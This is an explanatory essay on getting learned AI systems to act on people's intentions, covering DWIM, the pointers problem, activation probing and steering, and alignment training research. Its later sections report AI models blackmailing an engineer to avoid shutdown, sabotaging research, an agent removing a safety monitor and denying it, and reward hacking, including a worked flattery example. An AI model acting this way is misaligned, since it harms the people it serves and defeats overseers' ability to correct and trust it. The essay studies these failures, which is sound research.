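# Specifying "do what we mean" inside a learned AI system: finding its emotions, goals and plans

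## What does "do what we mean" ask of a learned system?

"Do what we mean" is the demand that a computer system act on the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording. The phrase comes from DWIM ("Do What I Mean"), an error-correcting feature that Warren Teitelman built around 1970 for programmers at the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want, later used the phrase for a much larger demand, that an advanced system work out what its users want and pursue it. Teitelman wrote DWIM's rules by hand, but a neural network learns how to interpret instructions through training, so there is no obvious place in it to put "do what we mean".

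### From typing errors to intentions

One night Teitelman was programming in Lisp, a language popular with early AI researchers, on a teletype whose sticking keys doubled letters. Each doubled letter made a name that the machine did not recognise, which stopped the work. In *History of Interlisp* (2008), Teitelman recalled realising that any competent Lisp programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he was typing, even without knowing what the program was for. He decided that the computer should make the same corrections. He dates the feature to 1970, but *Background and Acknowledgements*, a short history in the 1983 manual for Interlisp (as this Lisp system was called from 1972), dates it to 1968.

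When the Lisp interpreter, the program that carries out commands as they arrive, reached an unknown name, it called a function named FAULTEVAL, which normally reported an error. With DWIM switched on, FAULTEVAL first tried a list of repairs. The Interlisp-D Reference Manual's *DWIM* chapter lists them in order, with ten steps for an unknown variable, the last of which is to give up. One step checks for a 9 or a 0 typed in place of a parenthesis because the programmer didn't press shift, and another searches lists of likely names for a close spelling. If a programmer had defined a function called FACT and then typed FACCT, DWIM substituted the right name, printed a note of the change and continued the computation. In "trusting" mode it made most corrections without asking. In "cautious" mode it proposed each correction and waited for approval, but usually went ahead if the programmer didn't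 answer within a set time.

Teitelman (1972), in *Automated programmering*, observed that a surprising share of errors can be corrected without knowing what the program is meant to do, and DWIM handled only those. The paper ends with the hope for a better assistant that would work by "representing the intent behind a user request".

A story in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, shows how a close match to what someone typed can differ from what they meant. According to its entry *DWIM*, Teitelman added a DWIM feature to the command interpreter at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where the names of backup files ended in a dollar sign. A colleague typed a command to delete all the backup files. There were none, so the feature substituted the nearest match, a command to delete everything, and began to run it. The colleague stopped it after it had deleted about half a dozen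 files. The two commands had almost the same characters, but a person deleting old backups wants to keep the originals, and none of the feature's rules took account of what people want. A programmer could still prevent a repeat by finding the responsible rule in the code and rewriting it.

In writing on AI, the phrase covers harder cases, which spelling correction can't solve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives a small example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A satisfies his request, but he doesn't get what he wanted, which was "the box containing the diamond". To help him, a helper needs to know what he wants, what he believes, and where the diamond is.

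Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, ranks systems by how well they can do what their users mean, using the order "cure cancer" as an example. The lowest system has no model of human intentions, so its users must veto any plan that removes the tumour and kills the patient. A somewhat better one has a general notion of human health and so proposes fewer such plans. A higher system can report where its forecast differs from what its users expect, and one higher still has a psychological model from which it can infer why they gave the order. The highest system does what people would ask for if they knew and understood as much as it does. The entry also warns that users of a system that guesses right 99 per cent of the time may stop checking its plans, and so fail to catch the remaining one per cent.

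Some researchers would make doing what we mean an AI's central goal. In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Seth Herd proposes "do what I mean and check" as the goal for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. This approach is attractive because developers would not have to specify human values precisely and permanently. In the later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd says developers have in practice already adopted instruction-following as their target, but concedes that it now looks harder to achieve than it first did.

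Eudaimonia is a useful test case. Aristotle used the word for a human life that goes well as a whole, as distinct from pleasure or approval. Suppose someone writes to an AI assistant that runs a family's appointments: "Dad has been low since he retired. Arrange his week so that he's happier." The writer almost certainly means something closer to eudaimonia, with friends, some useful occupation, and a say for the father in how he spends his days. A week of television and cake might raise his reported mood, or a flattering chatbot might win his approval, without giving him any of these things.

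Here eudaimonia is what a user meant by an instruction. A developer might go further and make it the aim of everything the system does. That is a bolder choice, because the system could then act for people's good against their stated wishes. Yudkowsky advises human helpers to stop when the friend they are helping, on hearing the explanation, would no longer readily agree. Either way, the system has to represent eudaimonia internally, and its choices have to depend on that representation.

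### Written programs and trained networks

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large network has many billions of them. The calculation runs in stages called layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation, and the next layer takes it as input. If the incoming list is (2, 1) and the weights for the first output are 0.5 and −3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, which becomes 0. If the weights for the second output are 1 and 3, the sum is 2 + 3 = 5, which is unchanged. The activation is then (0, 5). In a large network the list has thousands of entries, and some layers do more elaborate arithmetic, but the weights still normally stay fixed after training, while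 each new input produces new activations.

People write the layout of the layers and the training procedure. The weights start out random. Training runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error, then repeats these steps an enormous number of times. A language model is a network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out behaviour, a rule called the reward function gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

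A system's reward may differ from what its designer meant. Quanta Magazine's column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) presents the old DWIM command as a small version of the alignment problem. It describes a programmer who wanted a robot vacuum cleaner to stop hitting the furniture. The programmer connected it to a network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner learned to drive backwards.

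In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI built on the brain's principles, compares a network's weights to the changeable variables in a video game, such as the player's health and inventory. The difference that matters for "do what we mean" is that a programmer named the game's variables and decided what each was for, while no one did that for the weights.

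Yet trained systems often do act on what people mean. Byrnes mentions a coding assistant asked to make sure a file has no memory leaks, a fault in which a program fails to release memory it has finished with. An empty file has no leaks, but the assistant will usually repair the code rather than delete it. Byrnes allows for exceptions, and doubts that this common sense would carry over to agents that learn chiefly by reinforcement. The assistant's behaviour comes from its weights, so no engineer can point to a line of code that keeps it from emptying the file, as a programmer could point to the DWIM rule that turned FACCT into FACT.

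### An agent in eight lines

An agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information and acts on it. The informal code below sketches an agent that plans. The comments show whether people write out what a line does or the system learns it in training.

```
repeat:
    observation = read_input()                       # written by people
    state = update_world_model(state, observation)   # learned
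    plans = propose_plans(state)                     # learned
    for each plan in plans:
        outcome = predict(state, plan)               # learned
        score[plan] = value(outcome)                 # learned
    do(first_step(plan_with_highest(score)))         # written by people
```

In the learned lines, a person chose the function's name and the size of its network, but what the function does with its input depends on the weights. The lines that update the state and predict outcomes use the world model, the part of the system's learned knowledge that represents how things are and what will happen next. The world model includes latent variables, which are quantities the system infers rather than observes, such as whether the father is content. The value function is the learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is by the standard the system was trained on. The planner is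 whatever proposes courses of action and selects among them, so in this sketch it includes both the line that proposes plans and the last line.

An engineer could add "do what we mean" to every message that arrives at `read_input`, and developers do give language models standing instructions of this kind. But the added sentence is only more input, and any effect it has comes from the learned lines that process it. If the agent interprets the request about the father at all, it does so when it updates its state, which may come to include the fact that the writer wants the father to have company. This knowledge about the writer, like knowledge of the father's address, does not by itself cause the agent to do anything.

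The `value` line looks more promising. We would like to replace its learned function with one that scores an outcome by the amount of eudaimonia it holds for the father. But `outcome` is a list of perhaps several thousand unlabeled numbers. For the new line to work, someone would first have to know whether any of those numbers represent a life going well and, if so, which ones and in what combination.

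People do write the last line, and could add a pause there so that the agent shows its plan and waits for the user's approval. This is Teitelman's cautious mode again, and the "check" in Herd's proposal. The pause is worth having, but its value depends on whether the user can judge the plan from the description on the screen, and in a learned system the weights produce that description as well as the plan.

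The sketch omits the reward function because it is used during training. Byrnes emphasizes this function most, saying that the source code of a brain-like AGI will have a slot for it that programmers can fill however they like, but that no one yet knows what to put there. One of Byrnes's examples, Google DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, shows how much the choice matters. If its reward were fixed at zero, MuZero would make random moves forever. But code in the slot has to compute the reward from something recorded, such as the father's answers to a questionnaire or the family's ratings, and eudaimonia is not recorded. The reward also affects the agent's choices indirectly. It shapes the value function during training, and the value function then scores the plans.

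The Quanta column objects to the whole search for a slot. It argues that human intelligence is bound up with goals, a sense of self and a social setting, so a generally intelligent machine would probably have to develop goals through some upbringing of its own rather than simply have them inserted. This argument rests on the human case, and machines may differ. If training is the upbringing, researchers can still look for the goals it has produced and the activations that carry them.

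Few systems divide up as neatly as the eight lines. MuZero comes close, because people wrote its search procedure and training filled in the functions that predict and score positions. A language model is one stack of layers, with no separate world model, value function or planner. The weights that help it recall a bus timetable may also help it judge whether a retired man would enjoy a choir. When it writes out its reasoning before answering, it can go through something like the loop in words, proposing a course of action, considering the result and revising, but the same stack produces every word. Each line of the sketch therefore describes a job that a capable agent has to do somehow. Researchers have to investigate where a given network does each job, and whether any job is confined to one place.

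### Emotions, goals and plans by the jobs they do

The same approach works for the states that people most want to find in such a network. In a person or an animal, an emotion is a state that arises from how a situation bears on them and that changes many things together, including what they notice, what they remember, which options attract them and how ready their body is to act. An emotion concept is an internal representation of an emotion such as fear, regardless of who has the emotion or whether anything is felt. The assistant needs a concept of loneliness to understand the message about the father, but the loneliness is the father's. Tests are needed to find out whether that representation also functions as an emotion in the assistant, shifting its own choices across many tasks. A positive result would still not show that the assistant feels anything.

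A goal is an outcome that a system represents and that its choices are organised to bring about, even as circumstances change, though researchers dispute how much of this a system must have before the word applies. Suppose the assistant books the father into a lunch club and the club closes. If the assistant finds him a walking group, and arranges a lift when the bus route changes, the means vary while the outcome, a father with company, stays the same. An assistant might instead have booked the club only because lunch clubs often appeared alongside retired men in its training. Its first booking would look identical, but it would have no goal of finding him company to guide its choices after the club closed.

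A plan is a sequence of future steps that a system represents before taking them and that guides it as it takes them. An assistant has a plan if it rings the club on Monday because it has settled on a Thursday lunch and needs a place before it can order the taxi. An assistant that only responds sensibly to each day's messages could fill the father's diary with the same entries without having a plan.

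Behaviour alone often cannot separate these cases, so researchers turn to activations, which they can read or change. To read an activation, a researcher runs the network on some input, copies the numbers at a chosen layer and applies a probe, a simple function, trained or computed from examples, that converts those numbers into an answer such as "the person described is lonely". A probe that answers correctly on new cases shows that the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher intervenes by changing the numbers partway through the calculation, then lets the remaining layers run and watches what the system does. The most common intervention is steering, which replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*. Here *v* is a concept direction, a list of the same length as *h* along which the concept is more or less strongly present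 (researchers usually compute it from contrasting examples), and α sets the strength of the push. Suppose a push along the direction for loneliness makes the assistant drop the television and book the lunch club, while pushes of equal size in random directions do not. This would show that the later layers respond to that direction when they plan the father's week, which a probe could not show. A large α, however, can produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, and the network's behaviour may then reveal little about how it works when left alone.

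## Why might a system understand our meaning and not act on it?

An assistant could work out exactly what the family means by "happier" and still fill the father's week with television, because a system can know what people mean without using that knowledge to choose what to do. Con artists often know very well what their victims want and cheat them anyway. Researchers disagree about how large this gap between understanding and action is likely to be in AI, and language models, which follow intentions well, have changed the debate.

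### The genie argument

People often used to answer worries about advanced AI by saying that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would be clever enough to know what we meant. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, argued that a machine unable to tell "maximize human pleasure" from putting everyone on a dopamine drip would be confused about much else too, and so would never become powerful. A machine that could tell them apart would seem to be safe.

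Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, answered with a story about a genie. The genie understands the wish "for my values to be fulfilled" better than the person who makes it, but doesn't care. In this argument, caring about something means only that the system's choices depend on it.

The argument starts from the difference between a system's model of the world and how it ranks outcomes. In the eight-line agent, these are the world model and the `value` function. Greater intelligence improves the world model, which will come to include what people want because that helps predict what they do, but this improvement does not by itself change how the system ranks outcomes.

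A system can fail to act on our meaning even if its programmers try to make "do what we mean" its standard and let its own understanding supply the details. They have to put that standard into an early version of the system, which does not yet understand the phrase. They must therefore express it through signs that they take to indicate the real thing, such as people's approval, and any error in the signs becomes an error in the standard. By the time the system is clever enough to notice the error, it is already ranking outcomes by the faulty standard, including the outcome in which somebody corrects that standard. It may predict that its makers would regret their choice, but that prediction is a belief about the world and does not change how it ranks outcomes. Instructing the system to adopt better values once it understands them has the same problem, because the programmers have to put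 that instruction in early too, along with some test of which values are better.

Bensinger accepts that someone might find out how to make a system care about its makers' intentions, and says that this would solve the problem. The argument is about timing. A finished system's understanding cannot guide the code or training that first produced it. (Some researchers hope to rewire a system's goal once it has learned the right concepts, which would avoid the difficulty if it worked.)

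Part of the argument is now outdated. Bensinger suspected that understanding meaning in general might be ten thousand separate problems, and that programming a machine to understand "be friendly" would be at least as hard as programming friendliness directly. Language models have since learned from text to understand most ordinary requests, without anyone solving those problems by hand.

### Pointing at eudaimonia

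*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) addresses what a developer would have to add if understanding is not enough. It treats a person as an idealised agent who acts to raise the expected value of a function *u*(*X*). *X* stands for the latent variables in that person's own model of the world, and *u* scores how good a particular state of those variables is. For the family, *X* includes whether the father has friends and whether his days seem worthwhile to him. The family has to judge these from his voice on the telephone, his diary and his answers to questions.

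But they want his life to go well, whatever they believe about it. Wentworth gives the example of someone who hopes that a person missing for ten years is living happily, and who may never find out.

The AI has its own latent variables, *Z*, which may divide up the world quite differently. The two models share only the observations *O*, such as the father's answers. Suppose *m* maps a state of the AI's variables to the matching state of the family's. In the lines below, E means an average over the possibilities a model allows, and the vertical bar means "given".

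```
u(X)                     how good things really are, by the family's standard
r(O) = E[ u(X) | O ]     the family's estimate of that, from what they observe
E[ r(O) | plan ]         the estimate the AI expects the plan to produce
E[ u(m(Z)) | plan ]      how good the AI expects things really to be
```

The average in the second line comes from the family's model, and the averages in the last two lines come from the AI's model. We want the AI to choose plans by the last line, which requires *m*. If developers train the AI on the family's ratings, they reward it for raising the third line instead.

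An example with invented numbers shows how far apart these can be. Let *u* be 1 if the father's life is going well and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the family thinks the two equally likely before hearing from him. They believe that a father whose life is going well answers a questionnaire cheerfully nine times in ten, and one whose life is going badly does so three times in ten. After a cheerful answer, the probability that his life is going well is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. After a gloomy answer, it is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. The family gives these probabilities as its ratings, which are reasonable.

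The AI considers two plans. In the first, he joins a choir and a walking group, and his answers still depend on his life in the way the family believes they do. In the second, a chatbot flatters him just before each questionnaire, so he answers cheerfully 98 times in 100 however his life is going.

| Plan | Chance his life goes well | Chance of a cheerful answer | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
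| Choir and walking group | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Flattery before each questionnaire | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The flattery earns the higher rating and leaves the father much worse off. The family did not reason badly, but their estimate relied on his answers reflecting how his life was going, and under the plan they no longer did.

The AI may represent the father's life correctly throughout. Suppose *Z* has some variables for his company, his occupation and his say in how he spends his days, and others for what he will write on the questionnaire. One candidate for *m* reads "going well" from the variables about his days, and another reads it from the variables about his answers. In training weeks when good days and cheerful answers always coincide, both maps fit the ratings equally well. In weeks when they don't, the map based on his answers fits better, because the family based its ratings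 on those answers. Collecting more ratings of the same kind will not help. Distinguishing what is true from what people would say is therefore a separate research problem. A later summary, *the pointers problem distilled*, gives a person's inner experience of happiness as an example of something that human values depend on but no one can collect as data.

The family could rate the plans themselves, and would probably reject the flattering chatbot if they read a plain description of it. Wentworth concludes that this works only when people can foresee a plan's effects, have an accurate enough picture of the world, and have concepts that fit the plan. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering. The family could judge a chatbot, but perhaps not a thousand small scheduling decisions that together cause the father's friends to stop ringing.

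Some of the variables people value may also correspond to nothing in the world. Some people value the happiness of ghosts, for example, and there may be no ghosts. Wentworth argues that trees are easier because they are a repeating pattern that helps with prediction, so an AI with a very different model would probably recognise them too. Eudaimonia seems to lie between the two. Friendship, occupation and a say in one's own life are real and often go together, but people who agree on all the facts about a life may still disagree about whether it is going well. Even if the AI has a variable that matches the family's idea exactly, someone still has to make the AI's choices depend on that variable and not on a similar one.

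### What language models changed

Today's language models already seem to cope with much of this. If someone asks one to arrange the father's week, it will probably suggest company and ask what he enjoys. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) quotes the researcher Matthew Barnett as writing that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, "generally does what I intend rather than what I literally asked". Barnett added that it follows basic instructions reliably and distinguishes moral from immoral actions somewhat reliably. He took all this as evidence that the "value identification problem" is easier than MIRI had made it sound. Nate Soares of MIRI had illustrated the older worry with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted broom fills a cauldron and then floods the workshop. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task.

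Yudkowsky replied that MIRI's concern had always been getting human values into a system's preferences, which is different from getting them into its predictions. This is the genie argument again. But Barnett had claimed both that GPT-4 knows what people value and that people can get usable judgments from it by asking. In the eight-line agent, a developer could have `outcome` described in words, ask a language model whether that life is going well, and use the answer as the score. No one could do this when MIRI first wrote about the problem.

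A language model learns what "help", "harm" and "happier" mean from ordinary text before developers train it to behave as an assistant. Bensinger assumed the reverse, that programmers would have to install a goal before the system understood much. Because the network already has these concepts, developers can use them in the later training instead of building a standard out of crude signs, but they still have to make the right concept govern the network's choices.

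Byrnes doubts that a model's judgment would stay reliable if a powerful planner optimised for high ratings from it. Developers already train reward models on people's judgments of good and bad answers, then use them to score a language model's output. If they push hard for a high score, the language model finds strange outputs that the reward model rates highly and people don't. With today's systems the result may be a harmless string of repeated words, and developers prevent it by penalising large departures from the original model. A more capable planner might find a plan that the judging model wrongly rates highly and that also works in the world, as the flattering chatbot does. Byrnes also points out that ratings of behaviour can't separate "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things", because the two maps agree on everything the rater sees.

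### Imitation and planning toward reward

Byrnes agrees that today's language models mostly mean well, and attributes this to the source of their competence. Random output would almost never achieve anything, so a skilful action needs an explanation. For a language model, Byrnes says, the explanation is 99 per cent that a person would write something similar in similar circumstances. For the "brain-like" AI that Byrnes expects to follow, the explanation would be that the action is part of a plan the system wants to carry out because of the rewards it has received.

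The 99 per cent figure comes with a partly invented illustration. In it, a network with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ probability of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. Training on text raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on people's ratings to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. Training on text accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95 per cent, and the rest of training selects among patterns that the network has already learned from people. The network picks up human desires and habits along with these patterns, because they shaped the behaviour that the text records.

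A system that learns by planning toward reward does not inherit this. It learns facts from observing people, but does not acquire their desires. For example, someone who sees Ahmed queue and come away with ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also have some desire to fit in and some concern for how others fare. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which an AI would lack unless its designers built them into the reward function. Understanding others' intentions does not require caring about them, and hunters use their understanding of their prey's intentions to kill it. On this view, a planner trained on the father's questionnaires would learn a great deal about loneliness and use that knowledge to get better questionnaire results.

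Byrnes applies part of the argument to language models too. Some of the friendly behaviour a model learns from text stays friendly when circumstances change, and a small part would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose. Human raters see the same friendly answer in either case, so training on their ratings does not favour the reliable kind. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards success by any means. Byrnes thinks this increases the treacherous share, and cites reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones. If this training came to dominate, the reassuring evidence from earlier models would count for less.

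The percentages are guesses, as Byrnes partly admits, and the forecast depends on a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on the essay, expects developers to reach any such system gradually, probably with language models as components, and expects many safety techniques to carry over. A planner that used a language model to understand instructions would fall between Byrnes's two cases. Its goals might come from the text, the rewards or both, and we could not tell which from its competence alone.

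### Writing the intention down

OpenAI has made something close to "do what we mean" its official aim. On 29 October 2026 it published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, with "faithfulness to human intent" as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want. The new text also warns against inferring a preference from what people might like to hear.

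Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to the father's case. OpenAI writes that a model fails people where they most need it if it follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. The model should therefore consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think. It may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of their later decision as one they have already made. An assistant following this would tell the family that the father might prefer a walking group to television, then let them, and preferably him, choose.

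OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously, partly because OpenAI would otherwise be deciding moral questions for everyone. Mowshowitz broadly approves of the new Model Spec but complains that many of its examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases.

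A model can learn what a document like OpenAI's Spec says without following it. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin adds that a week before publication, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial may mean that the agent understood it was supposed to leave the monitor alone, but it could also have been a simple error.

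### Teaching the reasons

The most detailed published test of how to close the gap between understanding and action is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In earlier Anthropic research, some models placed in fictional dilemmas blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The paper reproduces the kind of reasoning that preceded the blackmail. The model correctly recognized that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but chose to do it anyway, writing that its assigned goal justified it.

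Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, but the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with software tools. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in fiction often do. In a test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

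To fix this, the researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 generated examples resembling the test, in which the assistant always refused the unethical option. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then had the assistant write its refusals under extra instructions that led it to reason about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. This cut the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) cut it to about 1 per cent.

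A much smaller set, of 3 million tokens, did as well. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant advised them. The assistant had no dilemmas of its own and no tools, yet the training carried over to situations where it had both. In the last step of preparing the set, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. The constitution, by Askell, Carlsmith and others, includes honesty and respect for human oversight among those values. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the reasons in the answers evidently mattered a great deal.

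The rewriting also bears on the genie argument, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training material, so one finished model's understanding guided the training of another. Bensinger's point about timing still applies to the first model in the chain. The developers also had to be careful about which model wrote the material. They used Sonnet 4 because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. When they selected examples using an existing model of human preferences, the results were worse than with their simple filter for refusals, probably because that model was a poor judge of such cases.

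Training models directly on dilemmas similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. Different rules can produce the same good behaviour, so examples of that behaviour don't establish which rule produced it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by training models on documents about different specifications and then on identical examples of good behaviour, after which the models had different values.

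Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution together with stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In smaller models, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating, which is what worries Byrnes.

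Researchers checked whether models had merely memorised the constitution. Models that recalled it better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, which suggests that they had absorbed some of it. Yet models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a character's values as facts about that character without fully adopting them.

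## Can a concept such as eudaimonia be found inside a world model?

Researchers can probably find something like eudaimonia in a language model's world model. But there may be several related concepts rather than one, and which one they find will depend largely on the examples they compare.

### Why a predictor would need the concept

Much of the text that language models learn to predict depends on how people's lives are going. Novels, obituaries and advice columns often describe people who have money but are miserable, or who are tired and poor but wouldn't change their lives. Tracking whether a person's life is going well, separately from whether they are enjoying the moment, helps a model predict what they will say next or what a friend will advise. A system trained on behaviour would benefit from the same distinction, because people leave jobs that are pleasant but feel empty.

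The online essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that the concepts in a world model should have a consistent format, because any part of the system that uses the model, such as a planner, has to be able to look them up. Someone who worked out the format could then read many concepts at once. But the essay also argues that a system needs to keep only the information that affects its best choices, so some concepts might be missing. A self-driving car has to notice heavy clouds, because rain makes roads slippery, but it can ignore aeroplanes. By the same reasoning, an assistant would not need to represent the difference between a good life and cheerful answers on a questionnaire if its training never separated the two.

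Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is a more general claim. It holds that many different kinds of mind, if they learn to predict the same world, will use many of the same concepts, because some summaries of that world are more useful than others. For example, anything connected to a gear responds to the gear's angle and hardly at all to the positions of its atoms. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, separates this claim from a particular mathematical description of such concepts as information that is repeated in many places in the world.

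Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned that description into a theorem about translation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Alice's latent variable *L* is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

```
Mediation:    P(X1, X2 | L) = P(X1 | L) × P(X2 | L)
Redundancy:   L = f1(X1) = f2(X2)
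```

Mediation means that *L* accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so once we know *L*, learning one observation gives us no further information about the other. Redundancy means that we could work out *L* from either observation alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because it is all that two distant pockets of the gas have in common, and we can measure it in either one.

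If Alice's latent *L* is natural, it must be a function of any latent Bob uses that also satisfies mediation. Each observation alone reveals *L*, so *L* is part of what the observations have in common, and Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common. Conversely, Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's only if she could recover it from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone, because Bob could use either observation as his latent. Both results are robust to small errors in the conditions.

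In the pointers problem, developers needed a map *m* from the AI's variables to the family's. If "his life is going well" were a natural latent for the family, and the AI's variables explained everything that connects the family's observations, *m* would have to exist. But eudaimonia doesn't neatly fit the conditions for a natural latent. Let *X*₁ be the father's diary for a month and *X*₂ his friends' accounts of him. He can have a full diary and still be wretched that month, so the diary alone doesn't settle whether his life is going well, and redundancy holds only roughly. Mediation fails because the diary and the friends both mention the choir, which nobody could have inferred just from knowing that his life was going well. We could add the choir and every other shared detail to the latent, but it would then describe his circumstances.

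Wentworth and Lorell accept that natural latents do not always exist and that the interesting ones are usually approximate. Wentworth thinks the things people care about are probably natural abstractions, but is less sure about human values themselves, which vary a good deal between cultures. Even where the theorem applies, it leaves open how complicated the translation is. The translation might be a long calculation over thousands of activations, but the usual search methods look for a single direction.

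### Do different models learn the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell cite everyday evidence of convergence. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have singled out the likely meanings before they heard it. Neural networks contain many representations that people can interpret, and engineers have had some success in merging separate networks.

Other evidence suggests that a model's concepts may not match ours. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe image classifiers that recognise elephants by the texture of their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Researchers understood only in retrospect that a small network trained on a kind of clock arithmetic was using a Fourier transform, a method built on waves. A language model might similarly recognise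 flourishing by the earnest style in which people write about it.

Most of the systematic evidence comes from comparing models with one another. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. In one test, researchers take a large set of captioned pictures and list, for each picture, the ten others with the most similar activations in an image model. They make the same kind of list for its caption using a language model, then count how many picture-caption pairs appear in both lists. Other tests compare the arrangement of all the examples at once.

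Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher scores on such tests by chance. Measures of the whole arrangement rise with the length of the activations, even for unrelated networks. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600 pairs. Gröger and colleagues estimated chance scores by repeatedly shuffling which captions went with which pictures, then corrected for them. After the correction, the convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared, but the lists of neighbours still matched. On this account, different models place the same things near each other, but at different distances.

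Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the trend because of how it treats the best match among layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend with model size from upward (0.68) to downward (−0.85). When they compared layers fixed in advance, the trend for language models kept its direction, so they regard the wider convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) offers further evidence that models share relations between examples, using the shortest network of links that joins all the examples. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the links two models shared joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so this evidence mostly repeats the neighbour result.

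*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations may reflect shared spurious correlations, and so do not show that the models represent a single underlying reality. The models have learned from much the same human photographs and writing. For eudaimonia this is partly an advantage, since we want the human concept. But we could not tell from agreement between models whether they had all learned what makes a life go well or what people say about it.

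A study of single concepts gives more direct evidence. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) used neutral sentences to match activations between language models from three families (LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma). They then transferred probes for truthfulness and positive sentiment between models. The transferred probes achieved 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The models therefore seem to represent both concepts in corresponding directions, even though the matching used no examples of either.

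### Several things called happiness

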